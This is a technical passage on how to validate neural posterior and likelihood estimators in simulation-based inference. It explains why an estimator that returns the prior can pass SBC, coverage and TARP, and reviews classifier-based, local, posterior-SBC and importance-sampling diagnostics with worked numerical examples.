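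SBC can rank a function of several parameters, so Lemos and colleagues' statement that it can only be used for one-dimensional posteriors is too strong. Ranking the difference between the two parameters would expose the missing correlation, because the estimator gives that difference a standard deviation of 1.41 instead of 0.45. Unlike a joint test, though, this requires the analyst to think of checking the difference first.

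| | SBC on each parameter | Highest-density coverage | TARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity ranked | The parameter | The estimated density | Distance to a reference point |
| Needs densities | No | Yes, up to a constant | No |
| Tests parameters jointly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shows direction of a bias | Yes | No | Only with suitable reference points |
| Main choice for the tester | Which quantities to rank | None beyond how to express the parameters | Reference points and distance |

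A model can pass a joint test and still have large errors. Remy and colleagues trained two models on a Gaussian problem with eight parameters. The models' highest-density coverage errors were indistinguishable, although one model was much further from the true posterior.

For most estimators, an analyst who has run one of the three tests can run the other two with little extra computation, because all three use the same simulated pairs and posterior draws. Highest-density coverage adds L + 1 density evaluations per pair, which take little compute for a normalizing flow but, as Deistler and colleagues note, more for a diffusion model. TARP adds only distance calculations. Running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm, so the analyst should widen the bands accordingly.

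## Why an estimator that ignores the data can pass

An estimator that returns the prior for every dataset can still pass SBC, highest-density coverage and TARP, and the same short argument explains all three results.

### The proof

The tester draws θ* from the prior and simulates y. The estimator ignores y and returns L more draws from the prior. Leaving y aside, θ* and these draws are exchangeable, which means that swapping any two of them does not change their joint distribution. As with an exact posterior, the ranks are therefore uniform, and this holds for any function f that depends only on the parameter. Each test uses such a function:

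- SBC on a parameter uses f(θ) = θ.
- Highest-density coverage uses the estimator's density, which here is the prior density p(θ).
- TARP uses the distance from θ to the reference point. If the tester chooses that point without looking at y, the distance depends only on the parameter.

Draws from an exact posterior are exchangeable with θ* at every y, whereas draws from the prior-only estimator are exchangeable with θ* only on average over y, because θ* is related to y and those draws are not. A test can detect this difference only if its test quantity involves the data.

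Lemos and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a N(0, 1) prior and 50 data points per simulation, each scattered around θ with a standard deviation of 0.1. The exact posterior is about 70 times narrower than the prior. Over 500 simulations, the estimator that returns the prior still produced curves that followed the diagonal, both in highest-density coverage and in TARP with reference points drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The TARP curve left the diagonal when they set each reference point to the first data point plus a random number between 0 and 1, but stayed closer to it when the reference points depended less on the data. They leave users to decide whether an uninformative estimator is a risk.

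Many users have probably not considered this, because reference points are usually chosen independently of the data. Lemos and colleagues mostly drew theirs uniformly or from the prior. *Simulation based inference of the ionization history* (2025), a study of radio signals from the early universe, draws them at random in parameter space.

Photometric redshift codes estimate a galaxy's redshift, a measure of its distance, from its brightness in a few color bands. *Evaluation of probabilistic photometric redshift estimation approaches* (2020) compared such codes for the Rubin Observatory's sky survey. It included a control called trainZ, which ignores each galaxy's brightness and gives every galaxy the redshift distribution of the training set. On metrics based on the probability integral transform, the continuous version of the SBC rank, trainZ scored better than every real code.

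### Using only part of the data

Modrák and colleagues prove a more general result. Let t(y) be any reduced version of the data, such as the dataset with some points deleted or all values rounded. An estimator that returns the exact posterior given t(y) passes SBC for every test quantity that depends on the data only through t(y). The proof is the same as before, except that θ* and the draws are now exchangeable at each value of t(y). The estimator returns the prior if t(y) is constant, and the exact posterior given y if t(y) loses no information.

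This also explains why highest-density coverage does not help, although its test quantity q(θ | y) appears to involve the data. If the estimator uses only t(y), then q(θ | y) depends on y only through t(y), so the test cannot detect that the estimator ignores the other information in y.

In the running example, suppose an estimator uses only the sign of y. For positive y it returns the density 2φ(θ)Φ(θ), where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function, and for negative y it returns the mirror image. This sign-only estimator passes SBC on θ and highest-density coverage, even though it returns the same posterior for y = 0.1 and y = 4.

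Neural estimators can easily lose information from the data and still pass. Many have a summary network that compresses the data into a short vector s(y) and an inference network that turns this vector into a posterior. If the inference network is perfect but the summary network discards information, the output is the exact posterior given s(y), which passes. Olischläger, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision*, explain how training can get stuck in this state. Suppose part of the summary carries no information about some of the parameters. The inference network learns to ignore that part and returns the prior for those parameters. The training signal that could make that part informative is proportional to how strongly the inference network responds to it, so the signal is now close to zero. Training escapes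 from this state slowly, if at all, leaving an estimator that is informative about some parameters and returns the prior for others.

Unlike the prior alone, an equal mixture of the prior and the exact posterior can fail SBC. Some earlier papers claimed that SBC could not detect such a mixture, but Modrák and colleagues give a counterexample. With many draws, the rank under the mixture is the average of the ranks under the prior and the exact posterior. Each rank is uniform, but the two often differ, so their average is extreme less often and the histogram has a hump.

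### Errors that cancel

The prior-only estimator is wrong in opposite directions for positive and negative y. Let z be the share of its draws that fall below θ*. With many draws, z = Φ(θ*), which is also the probability that the simulator returns a positive y at θ*. The ranks therefore have density 2z when y is positive and 2(1 − z) when y is negative. The histogram slopes strongly in each case, but the slopes cancel exactly when the two cases are pooled.

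Many other wrong estimators in the running example also pass. For any number a, an estimator that returns

N(ay, (1 − a)² + a²)

has uniform ranks for θ and correct highest-density coverage, because θ − ay has exactly that variance over the simulated pairs. Setting a = 0 gives the prior and a = 1/2 gives the exact posterior, which is the narrowest member of the family. Setting a = 1 gives N(y, 1), which ignores the prior instead of the data.

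Modrák and colleagues built a more elaborate case by distorting draws from a correct posterior. The ranks were too low for datasets with a positive average and too high for the others, but each parameter passed SBC. They could not think of a realistic programming mistake that would do this, and suggest that such cases are mostly contrived. That is less reassuring for neural networks than for hand-written code, because a network that learns too little from the data will tend to pull its posteriors toward the prior, which produces errors of opposite sign on either side of the prior mean.

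### Test quantities that depend on the data

Modrák and colleagues propose choosing a test quantity that makes the errors add up instead of cancelling. For the prior-only estimator, the tester can rank θ multiplied by the sign of y. This reverses the ranks for negative y, so the ranks have density 2z whether y is positive or negative. The rank is then in the upper half 75% of the time instead of 50%, and in the lowest 5% only 0.25% of the time. With 100 simulations, 75 ranks in the upper half would be five standard errors above the expected 50. This approach uses all the simulations in a single test instead of splitting them into subsets.

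The sign-only estimator passes this test too, because the test quantity uses the data only through their sign. To detect it, the tester needs a quantity that depends on the magnitude of y.

For every incorrect posterior, some test quantity reveals the error. Modrák and colleagues prove this using the ratio of the true posterior density to the estimated one:

g(θ, y) = p(θ | y) / q(θ | y)

An estimator has uniform ranks for g only if it equals the true posterior, except in cases with probability zero. For any threshold s, the true posterior gives the set of parameter values where g is below s no more probability than the estimator does. If s is at most 1, this is because the true density is no higher than the estimated one throughout the set. If s is above 1, it is because the true density is higher everywhere outside the set. At every y, g(θ*, y) therefore tends to be at least as large as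 g for the estimator's draws. The errors all go in the same direction, so they cannot cancel across datasets.

Computing g requires the true posterior, so Modrák and colleagues recommend ranking the likelihood p(y | θ) instead. For the prior-only estimator, both give the same ranks, because g is p(θ | y) / p(θ), which by Bayes' rule equals p(y | θ) / p(y), and p(y) is the same for every draw at a given y. In the running example, the true parameter has a higher likelihood than 70% of the prior-only estimator's draws on average, instead of the 50% expected from a correct posterior. Ranking the likelihood also detects the sign-only estimator's error, because the true parameter is usually closer to y than that estimator's draws are.

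### How many simulations the likelihood needs

Modrák and colleagues tested this on a model with two unknown means. The prior and the noise are both normal, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and each dataset has n points. They ran SBC on estimators that ignored all or some of the points. Every estimator passed when the test quantities were the two means, as the theory predicts.

The exact posterior given n points has the prior's covariance divided by n + 1, so we can also calculate how much information each estimator loses. The table lists the loss in nats, units of information based on natural logarithms.

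| Points ignored | Information lost | Simulations before the joint likelihood showed a problem |
|---|---|---|
| All 3 | 1.39 nats | A handful |
| 1 of 3 | 0.29 nats | About 20 |
| 1 of 20 | 0.05 nats | Discrepancy still small after 1,000 |

The joint likelihood covers all the data, so ignoring one point out of 20 hardly changes it. The problem showed up much sooner in the likelihood of the ignored point alone. When the estimator ignored one of three points, the likelihood of a point it did use passed the check, so these separate likelihoods can also help locate an error. Modrák and colleagues suggest adding them when the code that handles the data is complicated.

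The likelihood was also the first quantity to show a serious problem with an estimator that had the right distribution for each mean but no correlation between them. The likelihood is less useful when the error lies in the prior. In the example of the formula with the wrong exponent, it was slow to show the error, while the log prior density was among the fastest quantities. The estimator N(y, 1) is an extreme case. Its draws scatter around y exactly as much as θ* does, so it passes SBC for the likelihood as well as for θ. Ranking the prior density would reveal the error, because the estimator's draws have a variance of 3 over all the simulations, while the prior has a variance of 1.

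By default, Modrák and colleagues recommend testing each parameter, the joint likelihood and perhaps a few quantities that matter for the application.

### Reporting information as well as calibration

Calibration results should always come with a measure of how much the estimator has learned. The most direct one is the log score, the average of log q(θ* | y) over test pairs, which is the training loss with its sign reversed. Subtracting the log prior density gives the estimator's gain over the prior:

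E[log q(θ | y) − log p(θ)] = I(θ; y) − E[KL(p(θ | y) ‖ q(θ | y))]

Here I(θ; y) is the mutual information, which equals the average gain from the exact posterior, and the last term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true posterior to the estimate. This divergence is never negative, so the average gain cannot exceed the mutual information. In the running example, I(θ; y) is half the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.35 nats. The prior-only estimator has a gain of zero, so its average log score is 0.35 nats below that of the exact posterior. With 100 test pairs, the standard error of the exact posterior's gain is about 0.07, small enough to distinguish the gain from zero.

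Delaunoy recommends the expected information gain as a complement to coverage. His formula uses the exact posterior, so in practice the analyst has to substitute the estimate. Doing this by evaluating log q at the true parameters, as above, penalizes overconfidence, whereas averaging the divergence from the prior over the estimator's own draws rewards it. The table compares both versions, along with posterior contraction, which *Sensitivity-Aware Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2023) defines as 1 − Var(posterior) / Var(prior).

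| Estimator | Coverage of 95% regions | Contraction | Gain from its own draws | Gain at the true parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 95% | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Sign-only | 95% | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Prior-only | 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow | 67% | 0.88 | 0.85 | −0.46 |

The narrow estimator looks the most informative when judged by contraction or by its own draws, but it does worse than the prior at the true parameters. Contraction is therefore meaningful only for an estimator that has passed a calibration test. An estimator can also err in the other direction, as in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026), where the amortized posterior was less concentrated than the exact one, so the information gain computed from it was consistently too low.

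Redshift researchers often use a different score, the conditional density estimation (CDE) loss. *Tabular Foundation Models Dramatically Outperform Bespoke Photometric Redshift Estimators* (2026) gives it as the test-set average of

∫ q(θ | y)² dθ − 2q(θ* | y)

The CDE loss estimates the average squared difference between the estimated and true densities, up to an unknown constant. Unlike the rank-based metrics, it penalized trainZ in the 2020 comparison. *Diagnosing the Effects of Spectroscopic Training Set Imperfection on Photometric Redshift Performance* (2026) still uses trainZ as a control and reports a much worse CDE loss for it than for the real estimators.

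The paper on tabular models calls the CDE loss a more reliable measure of calibration than the probability integral transform. A poor estimator is less likely to score well on the CDE loss, but the loss combines calibration and sharpness in one number. In the running example, it is −0.40 for the exact posterior, −0.28 for the prior-only estimator and −0.21 for the narrow one. The prior-only estimator is calibrated and the narrow one is not, but these values do not show that, so the CDE loss cannot replace a coverage test.

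Several recent papers report both kinds of measure. *From Mice to Trains* (2026), on inference from network data, reports calibration, contraction and how well the estimator recovers the true parameters. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) reports coverage, contraction and the log posterior density. Reporting both kinds takes little extra work, because the BayesFlow software computes calibration error and contraction from the same posterior draws.

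### When the likelihood cannot be computed

The likelihood is unavailable for most simulators, but the log score requires only the estimator's density and the simulated pairs. If an estimator produces samples without densities, the analyst can instead report contraction and the error of the posterior mean.

The analyst can also use test quantities that depend on the data. An exact posterior gives uniform ranks for any function of θ and y, so a rough substitute for the likelihood is valid. The analyst can, for example, train a separate likelihood or ratio estimator and rank its output. If this second network is poor, the test loses sensitivity but does not produce extra false alarms. The second network should not share a summary network with the estimator under test, because it would then miss the same information.

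TARP can also detect such an estimator if its reference points depend on the data. In the running example, placing the reference point at y gives the same test as ranking the likelihood, because the likelihood falls with distance from y. For the prior-only estimator, the ball then contains 30% of the draws on average instead of 50%. When the data are not on the same scale as the parameters, the tester could train a simple regression to predict θ from y and use the prediction as the reference point. The tester can also use a classifier to search for a suitable test quantity automatically.

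A tester with access to the network's internals can examine the summaries directly. Olischläger and colleagues look for the combination of parameters that correlates least with any linear combination of the summaries. A correlation near zero suggests that the network has missed that combination. When the tester uses the true parameters of simulated pairs, the maximum possible correlation is below 1, because even perfect summaries cannot determine the parameters exactly. In the running example, the maximum is 0.71.

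A contraction near zero can be correct, since some data contain little information about a parameter. But if another estimator achieves a clearly positive gain at the true parameters of fresh test pairs, the data must contain information that the first one missed. Even a crude regression with normally distributed errors can show this. If none of the estimators tried achieves such a gain, the data may still contain information that they all missed.

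## Learned tests and tests at a single observation

In all the tests so far, the analyst must choose what to rank, and a poor choice can hide an error. A classifier can instead learn the test quantity from simulated pairs by approximating the ratio of the true posterior density to the estimated one.

### Training a classifier to find the error

Yao and Domke (2023), in *Discriminative Calibration*, turn the check into a classification problem:

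1. Simulate S pairs (θ*, y) and take M draws from the estimator's posterior at each y.
2. Label each θ* "true" and each draw "estimated", and attach the dataset y to all of them.
3. Set some simulations aside, keeping all the examples from one simulation together.
4. Train a classifier on the rest to output d(θ, y), the probability that the label is "true". Weight the examples so that the two labels count equally.
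5. Compute the classifier's average log score on the simulations set aside.

If the estimator is exact, true and estimated parameters have the same distribution at every y. No classifier can then do better on average than d = 1/2, which scores −log 2, or −0.693. If the estimator is wrong, the best possible classifier outputs p(θ | y) / (p(θ | y) + q(θ | y)). Writing θ̃ for a draw from the estimator, any classifier satisfies

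½ E[log d(θ*, y)] + ½ E[log(1 − d(θ̃, y))] + log 2 ≤ JS

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the true and estimated posteriors, averaged over datasets. It is 0 when they agree and 0.69 when they do not overlap at all. Only the best classifier reaches equality.

For the narrow estimator in the running example, the best classifier outputs 1/3 at the center of the posterior, where the estimator puts too many draws, and more than 1/2 at points more than 0.48 away from it. The classifier labels 66% of examples correctly. Its score is −0.60, so the divergence is 0.09.

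The inequality makes the test one-sided. If a classifier reliably scores above −0.693 on fresh simulations, the estimator is wrong, however the analyst built the classifier. A score no better than chance is inconclusive, because the posterior may be exact or the classifier may be too small, badly trained or short of data.

Yao and Domke test whether a score is better than chance by shuffling the labels within each held-out simulation many times and counting how often the shuffled score is at least as high as the real one. This gives a valid p-value for any classifier and any number of simulations. The test covers all parameters at once, whereas SBC on each parameter needs a correction for multiple testing. On a problem with normal distributions, the classifier test always had more power than corrected SBC, and sometimes matched the power SBC reached with ten times as many simulations. Yao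 and Domke gave the classifier the estimator's log density as an input, which helps it considerably but is available only for some estimators.

Their largest experiment was on galaxy clustering, with 14 parameters, and each simulation takes around 5,000 CPU-hours. They compared the best single normalizing flow with a mixture of five flows, using 2,000 simulations and 500 posterior draws per simulation. The table gives the estimated divergences and their standard deviations for three ways of summarizing the data.

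| Size of the data summary | Best single flow | Mixture of five flows |
|---|---|---|
| 38 numbers | 0.015 (0.004) | 0.013 (0.004) |
| 151 numbers | 0.076 (0.007) | 0.044 (0.006) |
| 1,031 numbers | 0.068 (0.007) | 0.035 (0.006) |

All six estimators have small but measurable errors. Plots of the classifier's output also showed that the posterior for one parameter, the concentration of galaxies, was too wide. Yao and Domke conclude that the mixture is more trustworthy, which is plausible for the two larger summaries. But each number is a lower bound on the true divergence, and the gap between them could differ between estimators. A plain neural classifier without the log density gave clearly weaker bounds on the same estimators, which shows that the gap can be large.

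### Learning where to place the reference point

TARP can miss errors when its reference points are badly placed. *CoLT*, the conditional localization test (Chen, Bansal and Scott, 2025), trains a network that takes in y and outputs a reference point. A second network maps parameters into a new space where the test measures distances, so that the "balls" can follow a curved posterior. As in TARP, the rank is the share of the estimator's draws that are closer to the reference point than θ* is.

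Training adjusts both networks to make the ranks as uneven as possible. The analyst then freezes the networks, computes ranks for fresh simulated pairs and applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The pairs must be fresh because training can always produce some unevenness in the ranks of the pairs it used. Chen and colleagues prove that the largest deviation from uniformity, over all reference rules, distance maps and ball sizes, is a proper measure of distance between the two posteriors. Training may not reach that largest deviation, so the same asymmetry applies as with a classifier.

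In the first example, the true posterior lies on one of two thin, branching shapes, depending on the sign of the data. The faulty estimator adds noise that moves its draws slightly off the shape. With noise of standard deviation 0.015, CoLT detected the fault in 88% of trials and an ordinary classifier test in none. With noise of 0.04, CoLT detected it in 100% of trials and the classifier test in 6.5%.

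The comparison probably overstates CoLT's advantage. All the tests had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, so even a test that has learned nothing should reject about 5% of the time if that rate is accurate. A rejection rate of zero suggests that the classifier test was too conservative. In the wider benchmark, the classifier also used only one estimator draw per simulated pair, while CoLT used 500. Yao and Domke's version uses many draws per pair and might have done better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that poorly trained networks can miss real errors and that their benchmark faults are artificial.

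CoLT computes one p-value across all observations, as Yao and Domke's test does, so it doesn't assess the estimator at a single observation. The "conditional" in its name means that it checks for errors at any y.

### Regressing coverage on the data

To judge the posterior at one real dataset, y_o, the tester has to use simulations with similar data. Without some assumption about how errors vary with the data, no finite number of simulations could show whether the posterior is accurate at y_o.

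The local coverage test of Zhao, Dalmasso and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostics for Conditional Density Models and Bayesian Inference Algorithms*, treats this as a regression problem. It needs simulated pairs that the estimator did not train on:

1. For each pair, compute u, the share of the estimator's probability below θ*.
2. For each level α on a grid, record 1 if u < α and 0 otherwise.
3. Regress these ones and zeros on y. The fitted value r_α(y_o) estimates how often the true parameter falls below the estimator's α-quantile when the data are y_o.
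4. Average (r_α(y_o) − α)² over the grid.
5. Replace the u values with uniform random numbers, refit the regressions and repeat many times, to see how large the average gets by chance.

This test can catch the prior-only estimator in the running example. The estimator's median is always 0, but at y = 2 only 8% of true parameters are below 0, and a regression on y would easily detect this. At y = 0, exactly half are below the median, but only 17% are below the estimator's lower quartile instead of 25%, because the prior is wider than the true posterior there.

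Zhao and colleagues tested a similar case with two correlated inputs that both affect the outcome. A model that used only one of them had a flat histogram of u, but averaging the local statistic over all 200 test points gave a p-value of 0.004, compared with 0.894 for a model that used both inputs. The local tests also showed that the first model fitted well where the missing input was close to the value predicted by the other, and steadily worse further away.

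In another example, they estimated a galaxy's rotation angle from simulated 20 × 20 pixel images. Ninety percent of the galaxies were nearly round and the rest were elongated. The network with the best validation loss fitted the round galaxies well but gave badly biased posteriors for the elongated ones.

The result depends on the regression. A regression that smooths too much blends a small region of bad posteriors with the well-fitted regions around it. Zhao and colleagues found that the test's power was related to the regression's prediction error, so they recommend choosing the regression with the lowest error on validation data. They also recommend running the global test first and controlling the false discovery rate when testing many observations.

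The test handles one parameter at a time. For several parameters, the tester can use highest-density coverage in place of u, but even perfect coverage at y_o is then weaker evidence that the estimated posterior is correct. Suppose the true posterior at y_o is the right half of a bell curve, rescaled to integrate to one, and the estimator returns the whole curve. Every highest-density region of the estimate has exactly the right coverage, although half of the estimator's draws are impossible values.

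### A local classifier test

When researchers benchmark estimators on problems with known posteriors, they often use a classifier two-sample test. They draw from the true and estimated posteriors at one observation and train a classifier to tell the draws apart. The test cannot be used with a real simulator, which provides no draws from the true posterior at y_o.

Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues (2023), in *L-C2ST*, get around the problem by training one classifier on all observations, as Yao and Domke do, and then evaluating it at y_o. This works because the distribution of the data cancels:

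p(θ, y) / (q(θ | y) p(y)) = p(θ | y) / q(θ | y)

The best classifier over all datasets is therefore also the best classifier at each one. After training, the tester takes draws from the estimator at y_o and computes

t(y_o) = average of (d(θ̃, y_o) − ½)²

Computing t requires no draws from the true posterior, and with the best classifier, t is zero only if the estimated posterior at y_o is exact. To find out how large t gets by chance, the tester retrains the classifier many times on shuffled labels.

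For normalizing flows, a version of this test needs less computation. Running the flow backwards turns θ* into a point z, which should follow a standard normal distribution at every y if the flow is exact. The classifier compares these points with fresh draws from that distribution. The classifier's behavior under an exact posterior no longer depends on the estimator, so the tester can train the comparison classifiers once and reuse them for other estimators for the same problem.

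Linhart and colleagues tried both versions on two standard benchmark problems. In the easier one, with two parameters and two data values, the flow version reached full power with 2,000 test simulations, while a classifier trained on true posterior draws needed 5,000. In the harder one, with five parameters and eight data values, training the estimator on more simulations lowered the local statistic much faster than the statistic based on true draws. The local test thus overstated the estimator's accuracy, probably because the classifier had to learn from a larger space of datasets.

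They also applied the flow version to the Jansen–Rit model, which produces signals similar to brain recordings. They trained the estimator on 50,000 simulations with four parameters and 1,024 time points. SBC on each parameter detected no error. Highest-density coverage detected an error on average, and the local test showed that it varied with one parameter, the gain. The statistic t was smallest when the gain was near zero and grew towards both ends of its prior range. At a gain of 10, a map of the classifier's output showed joint posteriors that were too wide, with biases in three of the parameters.

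### Relying on a second learned model

The classifier, regression and CoLT tests all use a second learned model to check the first. Shuffled labels, simulated uniform values or fresh test pairs keep false alarms under control even if the second model is poor, but no similar safeguard limits the errors it misses. A pass is therefore informative only if the tester has some reason to think the second model would have detected an error that mattered.

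Linhart and colleagues recommend cross-validating the classifier and checking that its probabilities are calibrated, since the local statistic uses the probabilities and not just the labels. They also consider training a second posterior estimator as the comparison. They prefer a classifier because two different kinds of model are less likely to share a weakness and classification is better understood. They do not claim that classification is always the easier task.

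To check a test's sensitivity directly, one can damage the estimator on purpose, for example by narrowing its posterior by 20% at observations similar to y_o, and run the test again. If the test misses this fault, a pass on the original estimator does not rule out an error of that size. This check requires no new simulations, although most of these tests would need their second model retrained. The result does not show whether the test would detect faults of other shapes.

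### Posterior SBC

Posterior SBC, from Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, draws its test parameters from the fitted posterior instead of the prior, so that the simulations resemble the real data:

1. Draw θ′ from the estimator's posterior at y_o.
2. Simulate a new dataset y′ at θ′.
3. Use the estimator to draw from the posterior given y_o and y′ together.
4. Rank θ′ among those draws, repeat many times and check that the ranks are uniform.

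The reasoning is the same as for SBC, with the posterior after y_o acting as the prior for y′. The test needs no second learned model and takes seconds with an amortized estimator, but the estimator has to accept y_o and y′ together. This is simple when a dataset is a set of repeated trials and the network has trained on datasets of different sizes. A network trained on single gravitational-wave signals could not process two at once.

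Säilynoja and colleagues applied posterior SBC to two models of decision-making that combine choices and reaction times with brain recordings. The amortized estimators for both models passed ordinary SBC, at the size of the real datasets and at twice that size. On each of two real datasets, posterior SBC showed at most minor problems for the first model but severe miscalibration for the second in one parameter, the average time people take to encode what they see.

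They also used MCMC to fit a model with 50 groups of five measurements, written in two mathematically equivalent ways. Both versions passed ordinary SBC with 500 simulations. In posterior SBC, one version failed on a dataset in which the groups differed a lot, and the other failed on a dataset in which they differed little.

Säilynoja and colleagues describe a pass as necessary but not sufficient, since an error could persist consistently as more data arrive. They consider this very unlikely, but it seems less unlikely for neural estimators. The prior-only estimator, for example, returns N(0, 1) both for y_o and for the combined data, so the ranks of θ′ are uniform. Ranking the likelihood instead would reveal the error. An estimator that ignores the prior, returning N(y, 1) for one observation and the matching normal distribution for two, passes for every test quantity because it is exactly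 right for a different prior.

Posterior SBC can also understate an error, because it draws the test parameters from the posterior being tested. Suppose the narrow estimator also gives half the correct standard deviation for the combined data. Its 95% regions would contain θ′ 83% of the time, although they contain the true parameter only 67% of the time in ordinary simulations.

### When the likelihood can be computed

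Scientists who can compute the likelihood at any given θ can test the posterior at y_o without a second learned model and correct it at the same time. Dax, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, do this for signals from merging black holes. They take n draws θᵢ from the network and give each one the weight

wᵢ = p(y_o | θᵢ) p(θᵢ) / q(θᵢ | y_o)

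Draws from places where the network puts too little probability get large weights, and the weighted draws follow the true posterior. The average weight estimates the evidence p(y_o). If the network is exact, all the weights are equal. The more they vary, the fewer independent draws the sample is worth:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The efficiency, n_eff / n, is a measure of how good the network is at this observation.

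For the signal GW151012, the network's worst one-parameter posterior differed from a long MCMC run by a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.053 nats. Weighting reduced the largest difference to 0.0022 nats, slightly above the 0.002 threshold below which researchers in the field treat two posteriors as the same, with an efficiency of 12.5%. Across 42 signals, the median efficiency was 10.9% with one physical model of the waves and 4.4% with a slower, more detailed one. Several of the signals with the lowest efficiencies had known data problems. On data containing a burst of detector noise and no signal, efficiency fell to about 0.001%, or roughly one useful draw in 100,000.

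A corrected posterior can still be useful when the efficiency is low. In *Simulation-based Inference for Gravitational Waves from Binary Neutron Stars* (2026), the worst test case had an efficiency of about 0.2%, but a million draws still gave an effective sample size of about 2,000. Weighting reduced the error in the mass posterior from 0.355 to 0.0105 bits. The correction took about 12 CPU-hours, compared with 80 seconds for the raw draws.

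A high efficiency can be misleading, however, if the network leaves out part of the posterior. Suppose an estimator in the running example returns only the upper half of the true posterior, with doubled density. All of its draws then have the same weight, so the efficiency is 100%. The table compares this estimator with the earlier ones. The values of the local statistic t, which cannot exceed 0.25, assume the best possible classifier, and the efficiencies assume 1,000 draws.

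| Estimator | t, y = 0 | t, y = 4 | Efficiency, y = 0 | Efficiency, y = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Narrow | 0.02 | 0.02 | About 25% | About 25% |
| Prior-only | 0.02 | 0.18 | 87% | 6% |
| Upper half only | 0.03 | 0.03 | 100% | 100% |

The classifier detects the missing half because it compares densities that each integrate to 1, so too little density in one place means too much elsewhere. The weights give the ratio of these densities only up to an unknown constant, the evidence. At y = 2, the upper-half estimator's average weight is 0.052, half the true evidence of 0.104, but an analyst who doesn't know the evidence can't tell that the average is too low.

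The narrow estimator has a milder form of the same problem. Its tails are so thin that the weights have infinite variance, and the efficiency keeps falling as rare, heavily weighted draws appear. The efficiency is typically about 25% with 1,000 draws but only about 2% with a million, so it is worth checking whether it stays stable as n grows.

Dax and colleagues expect their networks to cover the whole posterior, because the training loss becomes infinite if the network gives zero density to a region where the true posterior has some. But a flow can keep the loss finite by giving that region a tiny positive density. If the region gets one draw in ten million on average, a sample of 100,000 will almost certainly miss it. The argument also concerns simulated training data, and a real signal may look different.

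An outside estimate of the evidence can reveal a region the network has missed, because the omission makes the average weight too low. For GW151012, a standard sampler gave a log evidence 0.15 higher than the network's, with an uncertainty of 0.09. Taken at face value, this difference would mean the network had missed about 14% of the posterior. Dax and colleagues then trained a flow on the standard sampler's own draws and repeated the weighting, which gave almost exactly the network's original log evidence. They note that the two calculations are not fully independent. Simulated pairs can also reveal a missed region, because the true parameter will sometimes fall there, where log q(θ* | y) is extremely low.

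## Checking a learned likelihood or likelihood ratio directly

Delaunoy ran SBC on a likelihood estimator for the falling feather, with a separate MCMC run for each of 1,000 test datasets, and the ranks were uneven (p = 0.0086). Either the network or the sampler could have caused this. Also, many physicists compare the likelihoods of different parameter values without ever computing a posterior, so they have no draws to rank.

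The alternative is to check the learned function on simulated data, without running a sampler.

### Comparing simulations with draws from the learned likelihood

A learned likelihood q(y | θ) is a distribution over data, so the tester can draw from it and compare the draws with the simulator's output at the same θ. Dalmasso, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Validation of Approximate Likelihood and Emulator Models for Computationally Intensive Simulations*, do this at one parameter value θ₀ as follows:

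1. Run the simulator at θ₀ to get a batch of datasets that the estimator did not train on.
2. Draw a second batch from q(y | θ₀).
3. Pool the batches and fit a regression m(y) that predicts the probability that y came from the estimator.
4. Average (m(y) − π)² over the pool, where π is the share of the pool that came from the estimator.
5. Shuffle the labels, refit and repeat many times to see how large this average gets by chance. This gives a p-value.

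The test is repeated at many parameter values to check whether the p-values are uniform between 0 and 1, as they should be for an exact likelihood.

Checking a learned likelihood or likelihood ratio is easier than testing a posterior at one observation, because the simulator can provide as many draws from the true likelihood at each θ as compute allows. Each θ can therefore be tested separately, so errors at different parameter values cannot cancel. Dalmasso and colleagues tested a faulty, constant likelihood, which makes the posterior always equal the prior. It passed SBC, as expected for an estimator that ignores the data, but their test clearly rejected it.

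The choice of regression matters when the data have many dimensions. In one experiment, the true and learned likelihoods differed in only one of up to 100 dimensions. Tests based on distances between datasets were the most powerful when there was one dimension, but they lost power quickly as irrelevant dimensions were added. A random forest, which can pick out the relevant dimension, did better when there were many.

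Dalmasso and colleagues also tested likelihoods for weak lensing, the slight distortion of galaxy images by matter along the line of sight. They counted the peaks in each simulated map and sorted them into seven bins. They used 50 parameter settings, with 200 training and 200 test maps at each. A Gaussian likelihood, the standard choice in the field, had the best loss of the three models they tried, but the test rejected it at almost every setting. A normalizing flow failed overall with 200 training maps per setting and passed with 500.

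The regression had detected, among other things, that real counts are whole numbers and Gaussian draws are not. A fault like this may hardly affect the inferred parameters, so a rejection should be followed by checking where the two batches differ. Small errors can also matter more than they seem to. Coelho Lopes de Sá and Sandesara (2026), in *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation*, warn that two separately trained flows can pass many one-dimensional comparisons while the ratio of their densities remains biased, because the two flows' errors are unrelated. This bias is one reason to learn the ratio directly instead of computing it from two flows.

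### The normalization identity

A ratio estimator cannot generate data, so the tester has nothing to compare with the simulator directly. But the exact ratio r(y | θ) = p(y | θ) / p(y) has a known average over data drawn from the evidence:

∫ p(y) r(y | θ) dy = ∫ p(y | θ) dy = 1

This is true for every θ, provided the evidence covers all the data that θ can produce. To use it, the tester

1. draws many parameters from the prior, simulates a dataset from each and keeps only the datasets,
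2. chooses a value of θ and computes the learned ratio for every dataset,
3. compares the average with 1, allowing for sampling error,
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 for other values of θ, using the same datasets.

In the running example, the evidence is N(0, 2), and the exact ratio at θ = 0 is √2 exp(−y²/4). Over the evidence, exp(−y²/4) averages 1/√2, so the ratio averages 1. An estimator that doubles every log ratio is overconfident and returns 2 exp(−y²/2). Because exp(−y²/2) averages 1/√3, its estimated ratio averages 2/√3, or about 1.15. With 1,000 simulations, this is about seven standard errors above 1.

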